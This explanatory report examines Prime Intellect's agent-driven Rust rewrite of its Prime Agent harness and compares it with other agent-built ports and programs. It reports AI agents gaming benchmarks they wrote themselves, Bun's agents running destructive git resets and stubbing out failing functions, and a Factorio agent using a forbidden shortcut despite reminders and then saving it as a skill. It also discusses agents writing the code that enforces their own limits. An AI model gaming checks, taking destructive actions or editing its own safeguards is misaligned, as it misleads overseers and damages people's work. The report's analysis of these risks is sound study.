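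Traces help make the benchmarks realistic. A developer writing a test session might include a few hundred short messages, while a recorded session might contain a 40,000-line test log and three compactions. But if the traces come mainly from Prime Intellect's own staff, they may not represent how other people use the program.

In Woolf's experiments with Rust libraries, published in September 2026, the agent's results depended heavily on its instructions. For a library that implements UMAP, a method for reducing data with many variables to a few, Woolf first told Claude Opus 4.5 to continue until the code was as fast as possible. The agent adjusted a few settings, gained little speed and stopped. Woolf then told it to measure the unchanged code and make every benchmark at least 1.2 times faster than that baseline, without tampering with the benchmarks. The agent reached this target and kept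 going.

A fixed baseline prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. Ten changes that each slow a program by 2% might each be mistaken for noise, but together they slow it by 22%. Requiring every benchmark to improve also stops an agent from speeding up one by slowing down another. Woolf's benchmarks covered several sizes of input, because a change that helps with small datasets may not help with large ones. Woolf ran them in Criterion, a tool that estimates whether a difference between two runs is more than noise.

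### Anthropic's work on claude.ai

Anthropic used a similar method on its own website and desktop app in August 2026. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and Issac G., 2026) describes 13 measurements covering four common activities, such as launching the app and sending a message. Claude looked for bottlenecks, built benchmarks and wrote the changes, while people set the goals and approved every change. They merged more than 3,000 changes without a rollback or an incident that affected customers.

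The 13 measurements improved by a factor of 3.1 on average. This is a geometric mean, the thirteenth root of the product of the 13 ratios, which is less influenced by one extreme result than an ordinary average, which would have been 4.1. The ratios range from 1.5 for starting a chat on the web to 19 for sending a message in Cowork, another Anthropic product.

These figures come from real users. For example, the time until a user could type on a freshly loaded page fell from 3,085 to 550 milliseconds at the 75th percentile, meaning that three quarters of page loads then took 550 milliseconds or less. The figures include slow computers and poor connections, which laboratory tests usually leave out. But they are available only after a change is released, and Claude often worked for many hours without waiting for a release.

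During that work, Wang and colleagues used laboratory measures, including the number of processor instructions that a piece of JavaScript executes. In a controlled setup this number is the same in every run, so one run of each version is enough to compare them. It is an imperfect substitute for time, because an instruction that waits for data from memory can take a hundred times longer than one that doesn't. They therefore used the counts to choose changes and the users' waiting times to judge the result. The main figures for Prime Agent come only from laboratory measurements.

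### How a benchmark can mislead

Agents can improve a benchmark score without making the program better for its users. *The benchmarkpocalypse* describes an engine that coding agents wrote for regular expressions, a notation for searching text by pattern. The engine appeared 40% faster than the fastest general-purpose engine, but a coding agent had also made the benchmarks, and some measured things that mattered little. On the held-out tests that seemed to matter, which the agents couldn't see while they worked, it was four times slower.

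The agents had instructions not to cheat or fit the code too closely to the benchmarks. Telling them that held-out tests existed worked better, though it didn't close the gap. Woolf's ban on tampering is therefore useful but probably not enough, and a developer should also keep some tests hidden from the agents.

A measure can also improve by more than users benefit. One of Anthropic's changes put a text box directly into the web page, so that people can type while the rest of the application loads. This helps people who want to start typing, but the application isn't ready five times sooner. An agent tuning Prime Agent could do something similar by showing the input line before loading the settings.

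Memory and speed can also conflict. A program that discards formatted messages uses less memory but has to format them again when the user scrolls back. If the benchmark measures only memory, an agent will make that change even if it makes scrolling unpleasantly slow. The parity checks wouldn't catch such delays either.

Prime Intellect's agents used both benchmarks and traces, which makes this kind of mistake less likely. It isn't clear whether the company held back any traces, or whether the published benchmarks are the ones the agents optimised for. If they are, the published gains may be larger than those in other situations. This is less of a worry for startup, which is much the same for every user, than for the memory used in one particular test session.

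### The published results

Thomas and colleagues compared the two versions in fresh sandboxes, each with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Both versions used a scripted model, so the figures leave out the time a real model takes to answer. The last two columns are calculated from the company's figures.

| Measure | TypeScript | Rust | Ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start until the program accepts input | 736.1 ms | 51.9 ms | 14.2 | 93% |
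| Resident memory with a 10 MiB session | 1,130.0 MB | 237.3 MB | 4.8 | 79% |

The company's summary also lists a roughly 13 times faster startup and 83% less memory at startup. The 83% applies just after launch, while the 79% in the table applies with a large session open, so the two don't conflict. It is less clear what the 13-fold speedup refers to. It may refer to another moment in the launch, such as when the window's contents first appear, or to a different set of runs.

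A cold start is a launch when no part of the program is already running, so Prime Agent has to start its daemon as well as its window. Since the daemon keeps running after the window closes, a user may see a cold start only once a day. Later launches don't have to start the daemon, so the new version may save less than 0.68 seconds on them. Testing in fresh sandboxes may also favour the new version. An operating system keeps recently used files in memory, but on a new machine it has to read the program's files from disk, which takes longer when there are many of them.

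The new version can almost certainly accept input before it can act on it. The agent runs all its actions in a Python kernel, and loading IPython alone usually takes several hundred milliseconds. Most users won't notice the delay, because typing a request takes longer.

### What counts as memory

Resident memory, or RSS, is the physical memory that a process occupies at a given moment. It excludes memory that the process has reserved but never used, and data that the operating system has moved to disk. Prime Agent runs as several processes, including the daemon, a worker for each session and the terminal interface. The figure for the whole program is therefore the sum of resident memory across the process tree, meaning the first process and everything it started.

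This sum counts some memory more than once. The operating system divides memory into small blocks called pages, and several processes can share a page, for example when they run the same code. Suppose three processes each have a resident memory of 100 MB, and 40 MB of that is the same shared pages. The sum is 300 MB, but together they occupy 3 × 60 + 40 = 220 MB. Linux offers a measure that avoids this double counting, proportional set size (PSS), which divides the size of each shared page equally among the processes that use it. Here each process would have a PSS of about 73.3 MB, and the three would add up to 220 MB.

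The error may differ between the two versions, because they may run different numbers of processes and share different amounts of memory. It probably explains little of the fall from 1,130 to 237 MB, but it could change the 79% reduction by a few percentage points.

It is also unclear whether the memory totals include the Python kernel. The rewrite kept the kernel, which should therefore use about the same amount of memory in both versions. If it uses 80 MB, for example, and the totals include it, the memory used by the harness alone fell by 85%, from 1,050 to 157 MB. If the totals exclude it, the memory used by the harness and kernel together fell by 74%, from 1,210 to 317 MB.

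In real work the kernel can use much more memory, because it holds whatever data the agent has loaded. The first release restarted the kernel after each compaction to free this memory, according to Prime Intellect's *prime-agent v0.0.1*. An agent that loads a 2 GB dataset will use at least that much memory in either version, and the 893 MB saved in the harness is then less than a third of the total.

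### The effect on whole tasks

A cold start that is 0.68 seconds shorter saves about 0.1% of a ten-minute task, and would save roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a task that takes three to seven minutes. Most of the leading combinations of model and harness average about three to seven minutes on typical tasks in Next.js, a framework for building websites, according to figures published by its developers.

Almost all of the remaining time goes to the model and to the commands the agent runs, such as compilers and tests, and a faster harness doesn't speed up either. Even if Prime Agent started instantly, a ten-minute task would still take almost ten minutes. Faster startup matters more to a person who opens the program to ask a quick question, since a delay of 736 milliseconds is noticeable and one of 52 milliseconds hardly is. It also helps when a script launches the program many times, since a thousand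 cold starts in a row would take about 11 minutes less.

Memory limits how many sessions fit on one machine. By simple division, 8 GB holds 7 sessions of the large test size at 1,130.0 MB each, and 33 at 237.3 MB. The real numbers would be lower because the operating system, the Python kernels and the agents' commands also need memory. But sessions on one machine share a daemon and some pages, so the second session may need less than the first.

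The test session is also unusually large. If 10 MiB is the size of its stored history and a token takes about four bytes, the history contains around 2.6 million tokens, more than twice what fits into GLM-5.3's context. Only an agent that has worked for a long time and compacted its context several times would have such a history. Most sessions are far smaller, so more of them would fit in memory with either version.

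For a swarm, the memory saving matters more than the faster start. If the saving were only 100 MB per session, a machine running 100 subagents would need 10 GB less memory. That could let a company rent a smaller machine or run more agents on the same one, if the processors and the model service can handle the load.

### Comparison with other coding agents

Prime Intellect says Prime Agent outperforms most other harnesses, which implies that at least one did better on some measure. A fair comparison would run current versions of all the programs on the same machine with the same session, and define readiness the same way for each. This is harder than comparing two versions of Prime Agent, because the competitors store sessions in different formats and have different features. It isn't clear how far Prime Intellect met these conditions.

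The published comparisons for jcode, another coding agent written in Rust, depend heavily on what is measured and how. According to an article from Noqta, jcode showed its first frame after 14.0 milliseconds and Claude Code after 3,436.9, a ratio of 245. jcode didn't accept input until 48.7 milliseconds, and the ratio for time until input is 72. With one session open, Claude Code used 386.6 MB and jcode used 27.8 MB, a ratio of 13.9, but jcode's semantic memory, a feature for finding earlier information by meaning, was off. With it on, jcode uses about 167 MB, and the ratio falls to 2.3. The ten-session comparison uses OpenCode instead of Claude Code.

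The 48.7 milliseconds for jcode and the 51.9 for Prime Agent come from different computers and different tests, so they can't show which program starts faster.

### How much of the gain comes from Rust

Some comparable projects support the company's view that most of the gains come from native code without a garbage collector. Vercel Labs' *agent-browser v0.20.0* records a similar move from JavaScript to native code for a program that agents use to control a web browser. Its daemon's memory use fell from 143 to 8 MB. Its cold start time fell much less, from 1,002 to 617 milliseconds, perhaps because the program still has to start the same browser.

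Ports between languages that both compile to native code gain little speed. Kling (2026) reports no slowdowns and mentions no speedup after moving part of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. Bun's startup became about 10% faster on Linux when it moved from Zig to Rust, according to its creator, Jarred Sumner (quoted by Willison). For Prime Agent, leaving its JavaScript engine therefore seems to matter more than moving to Rust in particular.

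The closest comparison is a separate Rust port of pi, the program Prime Agent descends from. *pi agent rust*, the port's developers' page, gives results for a large session on three setups. Node and Bun are two programs that run the same JavaScript code.

| Version of pi | Total time | Resident memory |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript on Node | 1,238.7 ms | 820.4 MB |
| JavaScript on Bun | 700.5 ms | 875.1 MB |
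| Rust | 250.3 ms | 67.6 MB |

Switching from Node to Bun cut the time by 43% without a change of language, although memory use rose slightly. Rust was therefore 4.9 times faster than the Node version but 2.8 times faster than the Bun version. It also used about one-twelfth of the memory, a larger reduction than Prime Agent's. These are the project's own figures and may be out of date. A later version of the page, *pi_agent_rust 0.3.0*, requires fresh measurements for any current figure.

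Other evidence suggests that tuning and redesign account for a good part of the gain. Anthropic made its website and app three times faster while keeping them in JavaScript. One change sped up the desktop app's startup by storing compiled code, so the JavaScript engine doesn't have to recompile everything at each launch. Prime Intellect might have been able to shorten the TypeScript version's startup the same way.

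The memory saving probably also has several causes. An idle JavaScript engine typically takes up tens of megabytes, so a handful of engines can't account for a saving of 893 MB. The rest must come from the session's data. Part of that may be due to the language, because JavaScript often stores data less compactly than Rust and keeps unused data for longer. Part may also be due to the old program's design, which may have kept several copies of the same history. The old program used more than 100 times as much memory as the size of the session, and the Rust version still uses more than 20 times as much.

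To separate tuning from the language, someone would have to measure four versions. In this table, the company has published only the figures for the first and last versions, and the other two are invented:

| Version | Cold start |
|---|---|
| TypeScript, before the rewrite | 736 ms |
| TypeScript, after equal tuning | 250 ms (invented) |
| Rust, before tuning | 150 ms (invented) |
| Rust, after tuning | 52 ms |

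With these numbers, moving to Rust would make the program about five times faster, and tuning would make it about three times faster. If tuning had instead brought the TypeScript version down to 100 milliseconds, the Rust version would have been less than twice as fast as that. The new structure is a third change, and isolating its effect would take further versions. A tuned TypeScript version would settle most of the question, but it doesn't seem to exist. To build it, Prime Intellect would have had to tune the old program as thoroughly as the Rust one.

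The third version in the table may be easier to obtain. If the public repository still has the Rust code from before the performance work, anyone can build it and measure how much the tuning improved speed and memory use.

No independent measurement of Prime Agent's speed or memory use seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A tester could install the last TypeScript release and the first Rust release on one computer, open the same saved session in both and alternate between them over several dozen launches. Ideally, the tester would measure cold starts separately from launches with the daemon already running, and report PSS with and without the Python kernel. Repeating the test with a small session would show whether ordinary users save as much time and memory as the large test session suggests.

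## How other rewrites and builds by AI agents compare

Several other developers used agents to write large programs in 2026. Two of these projects were ports, like Prime Intellect's. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Toub led GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime, the harness behind its coding agent, from TypeScript to Rust.

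The other projects had no existing source code to translate. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes agents writing a compiler from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports on experiments at Cursor, which makes a code editor, including one that produced a web browser called FastRender. According to Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026), a developer known as embedding-shapes found the publicity around FastRender so irritating that they built a much smaller browser with a single agent.

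| Project | New code | Time | Agents | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Agent | nine Rust crates | 2 weeks | 2,209 in total | not published |
| Bun | about 780,000 lines of Rust | 11 days | about 64 at once | $165,000 |
| Copilot runtime | over 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks | agents directed mainly by one engineer | $120,000 and three weeks of the engineer's time |
| C compiler | 100,000 lines of Rust | 2 weeks | 16 at once | just under $20,000 |
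| FastRender | about 1.6 million lines of Rust | — | hundreds or thousands | — |
| One-agent browser | 20,000 lines of Rust | 3 days | 1 | — |

The projects also differed in what the agents could check their work against and in how much people did.

| Project | Existing standard | Human role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Agent | the old program | built the checks, set priorities, tried the new version | replaced the old version |
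| Bun | the old program and its large test suite | one engineer directed the agents and read some of the code | replaced the old version |
| Copilot runtime | the old program and automated tests | one engineer led, teammates reviewed | in use, with one mode still optional in October |
| C compiler | compiler test suites and the compiler GCC | one researcher designed the tests and the harness | research prototype |
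| FastRender | no original program | engineers organised the agents | research experiment |
| One-agent browser | no original program | one developer directed the agent | small working browser |

### Agents, sessions and workflows

The agent counts in the first table measure different things. Carlini's 16 agents each ran in an endless loop that started a new session with an empty context whenever the previous one finished its task, so the project went through nearly 2,000 sessions. Prime Intellect's 2,209 is also a running total, so the comparable figure for the compiler is nearly 2,000 rather than 16.

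Sumner counts about 50 workflows, which are programs that go through a list of tasks and start several instances of Claude for each one. Up to four workflows ran at once with 16 instances each, for a peak of 64. The total number of instances must be far higher. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, and Sumner's procedure used four roles for each file. If every role on every file had a new instance, the first translation alone used 5,792 instances, more than twice Prime Intellect's total.

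The compiler had 16 agents working at once, Bun had about 64 and Prime Agent had at most somewhat more than 200, so the projects rank in a different order again by this measure.

### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

Bun combines JavaScript values, which a garbage collector frees, with memory that its Zig code has to free manually. Mistakes in handling the two together caused crashes and memory leaks, and Sumner wanted a compiler that would catch more of them. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

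Sumner asked for a literal translation that kept the old structure, whereas Prime Intellect had its agents reorganise the program. The preparation took about three hours of discussion with Claude, which turned the results into a guide for converting Zig patterns into Rust. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the work went through these stages:

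1. For each Zig file, one instance wrote the Rust version, two reviewers looked for faults and a fourth instance applied their findings. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the implementer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.
2. The agents removed circular dependencies between the roughly 100 crates, which exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. They divided these up by crate and fixed them.
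3. They got simple commands to run, beginning with the one that prints Bun's version number.
4. They worked through the failing tests, first on one machine and then on servers for Linux, macOS and Windows. Two days after the first run on the servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.
5. When every test passed on every platform, Sumner checked that the tests had really run, tried a number of commands by hand and merged the code on 14 May.

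The full translation went wrong within about two minutes. One agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside all unsaved changes in a folder. Another ran `git stash pop`, which brings them back, and an agent then ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which throws them away. The agents shared a folder, so these commands affected all the agents' work. Prime Intellect avoided this by giving each implementer its own worktree, but Bun's repository was so large that one copy per agent would have filled the disk. Sumner banned the commands and split the agents among four worktrees.

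Later, when told to make all the crates compile, the agents took the instruction too literally and replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem was gone a few hours later. He generally corrected the instructions instead of fixing files by hand, because the same fault would probably have come back in the next file.

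Sumner could reuse Bun's TypeScript tests for the port. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team had fixed by July. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. This is a simplified version of one of them:

```text
Zig     assert(add_file(name) == expected);
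Rust    debug_assert!(add_file(name) == expected);
```

The Zig program adds the file in every build. Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and the function call inside it out of release builds, so the released Rust program never added the file. As a result, Bun's development server sometimes failed to update a page after a change. The debug build worked, so a comparison using only that build would have found no difference.

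### Fourteen weeks from merge to release

The 11 days cover only the work up to the merge. Anthropic put the Rust version of Bun into Claude Code on 17 June, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program. The stable release, Bun 1.4, did not come out until 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Sumner had announced it for 7 July, and Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists several later dates that also passed without a release.

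The port can't account for the whole delay, because the release included much other work. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists many new features, over 2,900 fixed issues and 1,517 more passing tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool and set up continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. By July, 100 billion fuzzing runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

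*Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports 166 more fixed issues on 10 October, but doesn't separate bugs introduced by the port from older ones. In November, *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (エンジニアノート, 2026) described moving two small projects from Bun 1.3 to 1.4. Four things broke, including a settings file whose loose formatting the old version had accepted. Small edits fixed all four, and at least the stricter reading of settings looks deliberate.

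Prime Agent was released eight days after its recorded sessions ended, but Bun is a much older program with 22 million downloads a month, and its users depend on many more details of its behaviour.

### GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime

The Copilot runtime is the closest match to Prime Agent, since both are harnesses that moved from TypeScript to Rust. It runs sessions, tools and model calls for GitHub's command-line agent and for several code editors. GitHub wanted programs written in six languages to be able to run it inside their own processes. This was difficult because the old version needed Node.js and its JavaScript engine.

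Toub replaced the runtime piece by piece while people were using it. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that each pull request ported one component and that GitHub shipped 135 releases during the port. The whole port took 128 pull requests, according to *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026). Old and new parts worked together through N-API, an interface that lets Node.js programs call code written in other languages. The rest of the team kept adding features during the port, Toub writes in a passage quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026).

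With this approach, a new fault probably comes from the component that has just changed, and the team can restore its old version. But somebody has to write temporary code to connect the two languages and later remove it, which is why Sumner ported everything at once. Prime Intellect merged one feature at a time, but its users got the whole new program in a single release.

Toub estimated that the migration took about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of working time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026) considers this true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other languages.

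Jovanović also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. The average pull request added about 6,250 lines, and someone reading 400 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to read the whole port. So the automated tests and the gradual release had to catch much of what a human reviewer might have found.

In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust runtime was 3 to 6 times faster as a separate process and 6 to 21 times faster inside the calling program. A good part of the larger speedup probably comes from not having to pass messages between two processes. The in-process mode was still optional in early October.

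### How GCC kept 16 agents busy

Carlini's compiler translates C programs into machine code. The agents that built it had no internet access and no coordinator. To claim a task, an agent created a text file named after it, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second choose another. Some agents had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or speeding up the compiler.

This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel was a single pass-or-fail task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

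Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. Suppose the new compiler compiles 128 files and the kernel fails. The script can compile half of those files with GCC instead and try again. If one file is at fault, about seven steps will find it. Each agent had a different selection, so it could work on a different bug. Some faults appeared only when two files were compiled together, and finding those took a further search.

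The finished compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with none. Near the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations without fully succeeding.

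Scott Chacon's Grit, a reimplementation of Git, belongs to the same group because it can also be compared with an established program. Git's tests are mostly shell scripts that run Git commands and check the results, so developers can use many of them to test a version written in any language.

### Two browsers, one of them by a single agent

Lin reports "hundreds of concurrent agents" on a single project, more than a million lines of code and trillions of tokens. Willison (2026) mentions thousands of parallel agents in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an account of an interview with Lin. The larger number may refer to a different run or a total over time.

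Cursor's agents at first coordinated as equals through a shared file system. According to Plushcap's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a summary of Lin's post, this caused bottlenecks and made the agents avoid risky tasks. Cursor then introduced a hierarchy, which Willison (2026) describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Prime Intellect also separated planning from writing, but it was rewriting an existing program, while Cursor's agents were building a new browser and their judge had no working original to compare it with.

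The one-agent browser took three days to build and has about one-eightieth as many lines of code as FastRender. It saves a lot of code by using the operating system's own software to draw text and images. When Willison opened his own blog in it, the layout was right and only one image was missing.

The comparison shows that a basic browser doesn't need a swarm of agents, although Willison had expected the task to require one, along with millions of lines of code. Nobody has run the two browsers through the same set of tests, so the comparison doesn't show that Cursor's other agents achieved nothing.

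### Whether the number of agents explains success

These projects give some evidence about the effect of using more agents, but none of them varied the number of agents while keeping everything else the same. Measuring the effect would require running one port several times, for example with 4, 16 and 64 agents, and comparing the time, cost and remaining faults.

More agents clearly help finish a large job quickly. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) describes how one person guided agents through hundreds of small prompts to move part of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine to Rust, producing about 25,000 lines in two weeks. Bun's agents translated about 49,000 lines of Zig a day. Both ports succeeded, so the main benefit of Bun's much larger number of agents was speed.

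That advantage lasts only while there are enough separate tasks. When 972 test files are failing, 64 agents can take about 15 each, but once only 23 are left, at least 41 agents have nothing to do unless several work on the same file. In the compiler project, 16 agents did no better than one on the Linux kernel until Carlini found a way to split the problem. Better checks can therefore let a project use more agents.

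Extra agents also get in each other's way. Carlini's agents often had to resolve conflicting changes. On the machine that ran Bun's agents, one slow search could block the disk for minutes, and heavy tests crashed the machine several times. Prime Intellect moved its compiling and testing to sandboxes, which avoids much of this problem but complicates the setup.

The model probably matters more than the number of agents. Carlini gave the compiler task to a series of Claude models. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Carlini also kept improving the harness, so better models may not explain all of the progress.

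This suggests that the old program and the parity checks contributed more to the Prime Agent rewrite than the size of the swarm, which had 2,209 agents. A smaller swarm could perhaps have done the same work in a month.

### The dispute over unread code

The Bun port drew the most criticism, partly because so many people use Bun. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) objects that Sumner relied on the test suite to justify merging a million lines of unreviewed code, even though the same suite had missed the many bugs Sumner complained of in the Zig version. Both have an interest in the matter, since Kelley created Zig and Sumner works for the company that sells the model.

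Kelley is right about the tests, but the port also had to pass the Rust compiler, which rejects many of the memory errors the tests had missed. The faults most likely to remain are those that compile and that the tests don't cover, such as the function call that disappeared.

Two agents reviewed every change, and Sumner reports checking their work and reading much of the code beside the original, so "unreviewed" is also too strong. Still, the merge added 1,009,272 lines after 11 days of work, or about 92,000 a day, which is more than anyone can read. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified. Prime Intellect also reduced human review, so its agents' work raises the same concern.

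### Maintaining what the agents wrote

On maintenance, Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust code, because it has the same structure. As a result, much of it doesn't read like normal Rust. In a Zig forum discussion, also called *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, one participant argues that the money spent so far has added technical debt (work put off until later) and that a proper rewrite will cost more. Sumner had planned to improve the code gradually after the release.

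Prime Intellect made the opposite choice. Its new code should fit Rust better from the start, but employees who knew the old files have to learn a new layout.

Familiar code helps a team only while people still work on it. Shortly before the August release, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests. In the previous month, Bun's main bot had made 15,800 commits (saved sets of changes) and Sumner had made 790. At that ratio, the team may no longer know the code well within a few months, even if every change is correct.

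In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto argues that Bun has shown it could move to almost any language in a week or two, so Rust is replaceable too. If so, awkward code is less of a burden, because agents can rewrite it again. But another rewrite would need an equally good test suite, which somebody has to maintain, and Bun took 14 weeks to get from merge to release, which suggests that a week or two is too optimistic.

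Piirainen also thinks that the number of `unsafe` blocks undermines the case for Rust. Sumner reports that about 4% of the code is inside them, and that most are a single line dealing with a C or C++ library. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) favours the rewrite and used two AI models to judge the technical arguments. It takes the middle position that Rust confines the danger to fewer places but can't check what a C library does. In one case, the new code compiled but freed memory that a C library was still using. A reviewing agent caught the fault before the merge.

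### Whether the rewrites were worth the money

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year for the port. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* compares the $165,000 spent on tokens to one engineer's annual salary at a mid-tier American company and quotes Hashimoto calling it "an incredible deal". By that comparison, the tokens cost about a third as much as the engineers would have. The $165,000 doesn't include Sumner's time or anything after the merge.

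Sumner doubts that Bun would ever have paid for a rewrite by hand, and says the real alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. Piirainen suggests that Bun could instead have spent the same AI effort cleaning up the Zig code. AkitaOnRails accepts that this might have worked and that nobody knows which would have been cheaper.

Kelley likewise argues that Bun could have made some of the gains without changing language, and Sumner's figures partly support this. On Linux, the program shrank from 88 to 70 MB, but only 6.8 MB of that reduction came from the initial port. Kelley also asks how long the new version takes to compile. For comparison, Zig's own compiler, which is similar in size to the old Bun, builds from scratch in 16 seconds. Slow builds would make every later change take longer, for both people and agents.

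The three projects with published costs each cost 15 to 21 cents per line of finished code. Bun's token figures also provide a way to estimate the cost of the Prime Agent rewrite. About 92% of Bun's 78.6 billion tokens were cached input, 7.5% new input and 0.9% output. With the same mix at Z.ai's prices, the 228.7 billion tokens of Prime Intellect's rewrite would cost about $87,000, close to the lower of the two earlier estimates at those prices.

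Gergely names three conditions for repeating Bun's success: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, a very strong test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well the attempt will work. Prime Intellect had the people and the tokens, and it built many of its checks specifically for the rewrite.

Many older systems would not meet the first two conditions. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, by van Deursen, responds to a Microsoft job advertisement with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise several million lines in months, and worries that board members in government and finance will believe it. Bun and the Copilot runtime don't settle that dispute, because neither has many more than a million lines, and both had automated tests and developers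 who still knew the old code.

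## In what sense the agent improved itself

Prime Intellect has described Prime Agent as improving itself in two ways. The August launch post called it self-improving because an agent can edit its own stored notes and skills. In October, Thomas and colleagues wrote that Prime Agent had rewritten itself, meaning its source code. Researchers also use "self-improving" for systems that train a better version of their own model.

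| Kind of self-improvement | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Editing notes | text and small programs that the agent can use later | the harness and the model |
| Rewriting the harness | the program around the model | the model |
| Training the model | the model's weights | often the harness |

The agents rewrote the harness in Rust and left the weights of GLM-5.3 unchanged. This was an unusual kind of self-improvement, because they had to preserve the old program's behaviour. The new version is faster and more reliable, but if the agents preserved that behaviour, a model receives the same text in both versions and should solve the same tasks. The parity checks would even have flagged a change that helped the model, such as a clearer explanation of its tools, because the two versions' requests would no longer have matched.

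### How /refine edits notes and skills

Prime Agent edits its notes with a command called `/refine`. It can change four kinds of entry: prompt notes, which hold instructions; memories, which hold facts; skills, which hold procedures the agent can run; and descriptions of subagents for recurring jobs. Suppose an agent's code fails to compile in three new sandboxes because each lacks the same library. A refinement could then go like this:

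1. The agent notices the repeated failure and calls `refine.run()`, with a short description of what it wants to keep.
2. A separate model call reads the relevant part of the session's history, including what the agent tried and what happened. This runs in the background, so the agent can carry on working.
3. The model proposes the smallest useful edit, here a memory that says to install the library first.
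4. The harness applies the edit between two turns, records the reason for it and adds the memory to the text the model receives from then on.

An entry normally belongs to one session, but the agent can ask to make it available to later ones. The harness keeps earlier versions, so a user can undo a bad edit by its identifier. Undoing an edit doesn't reverse its effects, so any files a faulty skill has already deleted stay deleted. `/refine` can't change the base prompt, which contains the main standing instructions.

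### The shortcut in Factorio

The factory-building game Factorio shows both the use and the danger of `/refine`. Karten and colleagues report that the agent turned failures into memories and successes into skills, designed better factory layouts and reached production scores above 100,000 within hours. They report no matching run without `/refine`, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the saved memories and skills rather than the model's ordinary problem-solving.

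The agent also found a way to create materials directly inside its machines, which breaks the rules of the game. It used this shortcut despite regular reminders not to cheat, then saved it as a skill. `/refine` worked as designed, because it keeps whatever appears to improve outcomes, and the shortcut raised the score.

Karten and colleagues call this the central safety failure of such refinement and draw three conclusions. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, which in Factorio would mean no access to the commands that create materials. Something other than the agent should check the state of the world, for example by comparing the materials used with those mined. People should also be able to trace and remove bad edits. This last safeguard is the weakest on its own, because someone must first notice that a rising score is a bad sign.

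Rewriting the harness raises a similar problem. `/refine` can't change the base prompt, but agents that rewrite the whole program also write the code that enforces this rule, sets token limits, and controls who may message whom. In the port, the new code presumably had little effect on the agents writing it, since they needed a working version of Prime Agent to run in. Separate verifiers and people at the company also tested the new code before the release.

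### Prime Agent's score on ARC-AGI-3

If a harness makes a large difference to what a model can do, then agents that rewrite harnesses could make themselves much more capable without training. The most striking evidence of such a difference is Prime Agent's score of 95.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, compared with about 30% reported elsewhere for the same model, Claude Opus 5. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

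The 95.5% is the best of three runs, and the others scored 95.0% and 95.2%. The results are consistent, but only the best run beat the human expert baseline of 95.4%, by 0.1 percentage points.

The 30% comes from a different setup, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the harness. Karten and colleagues also ran competing harnesses with matched prompts and settings, but these runs scored below the published results, so using the published figures favored those harnesses.

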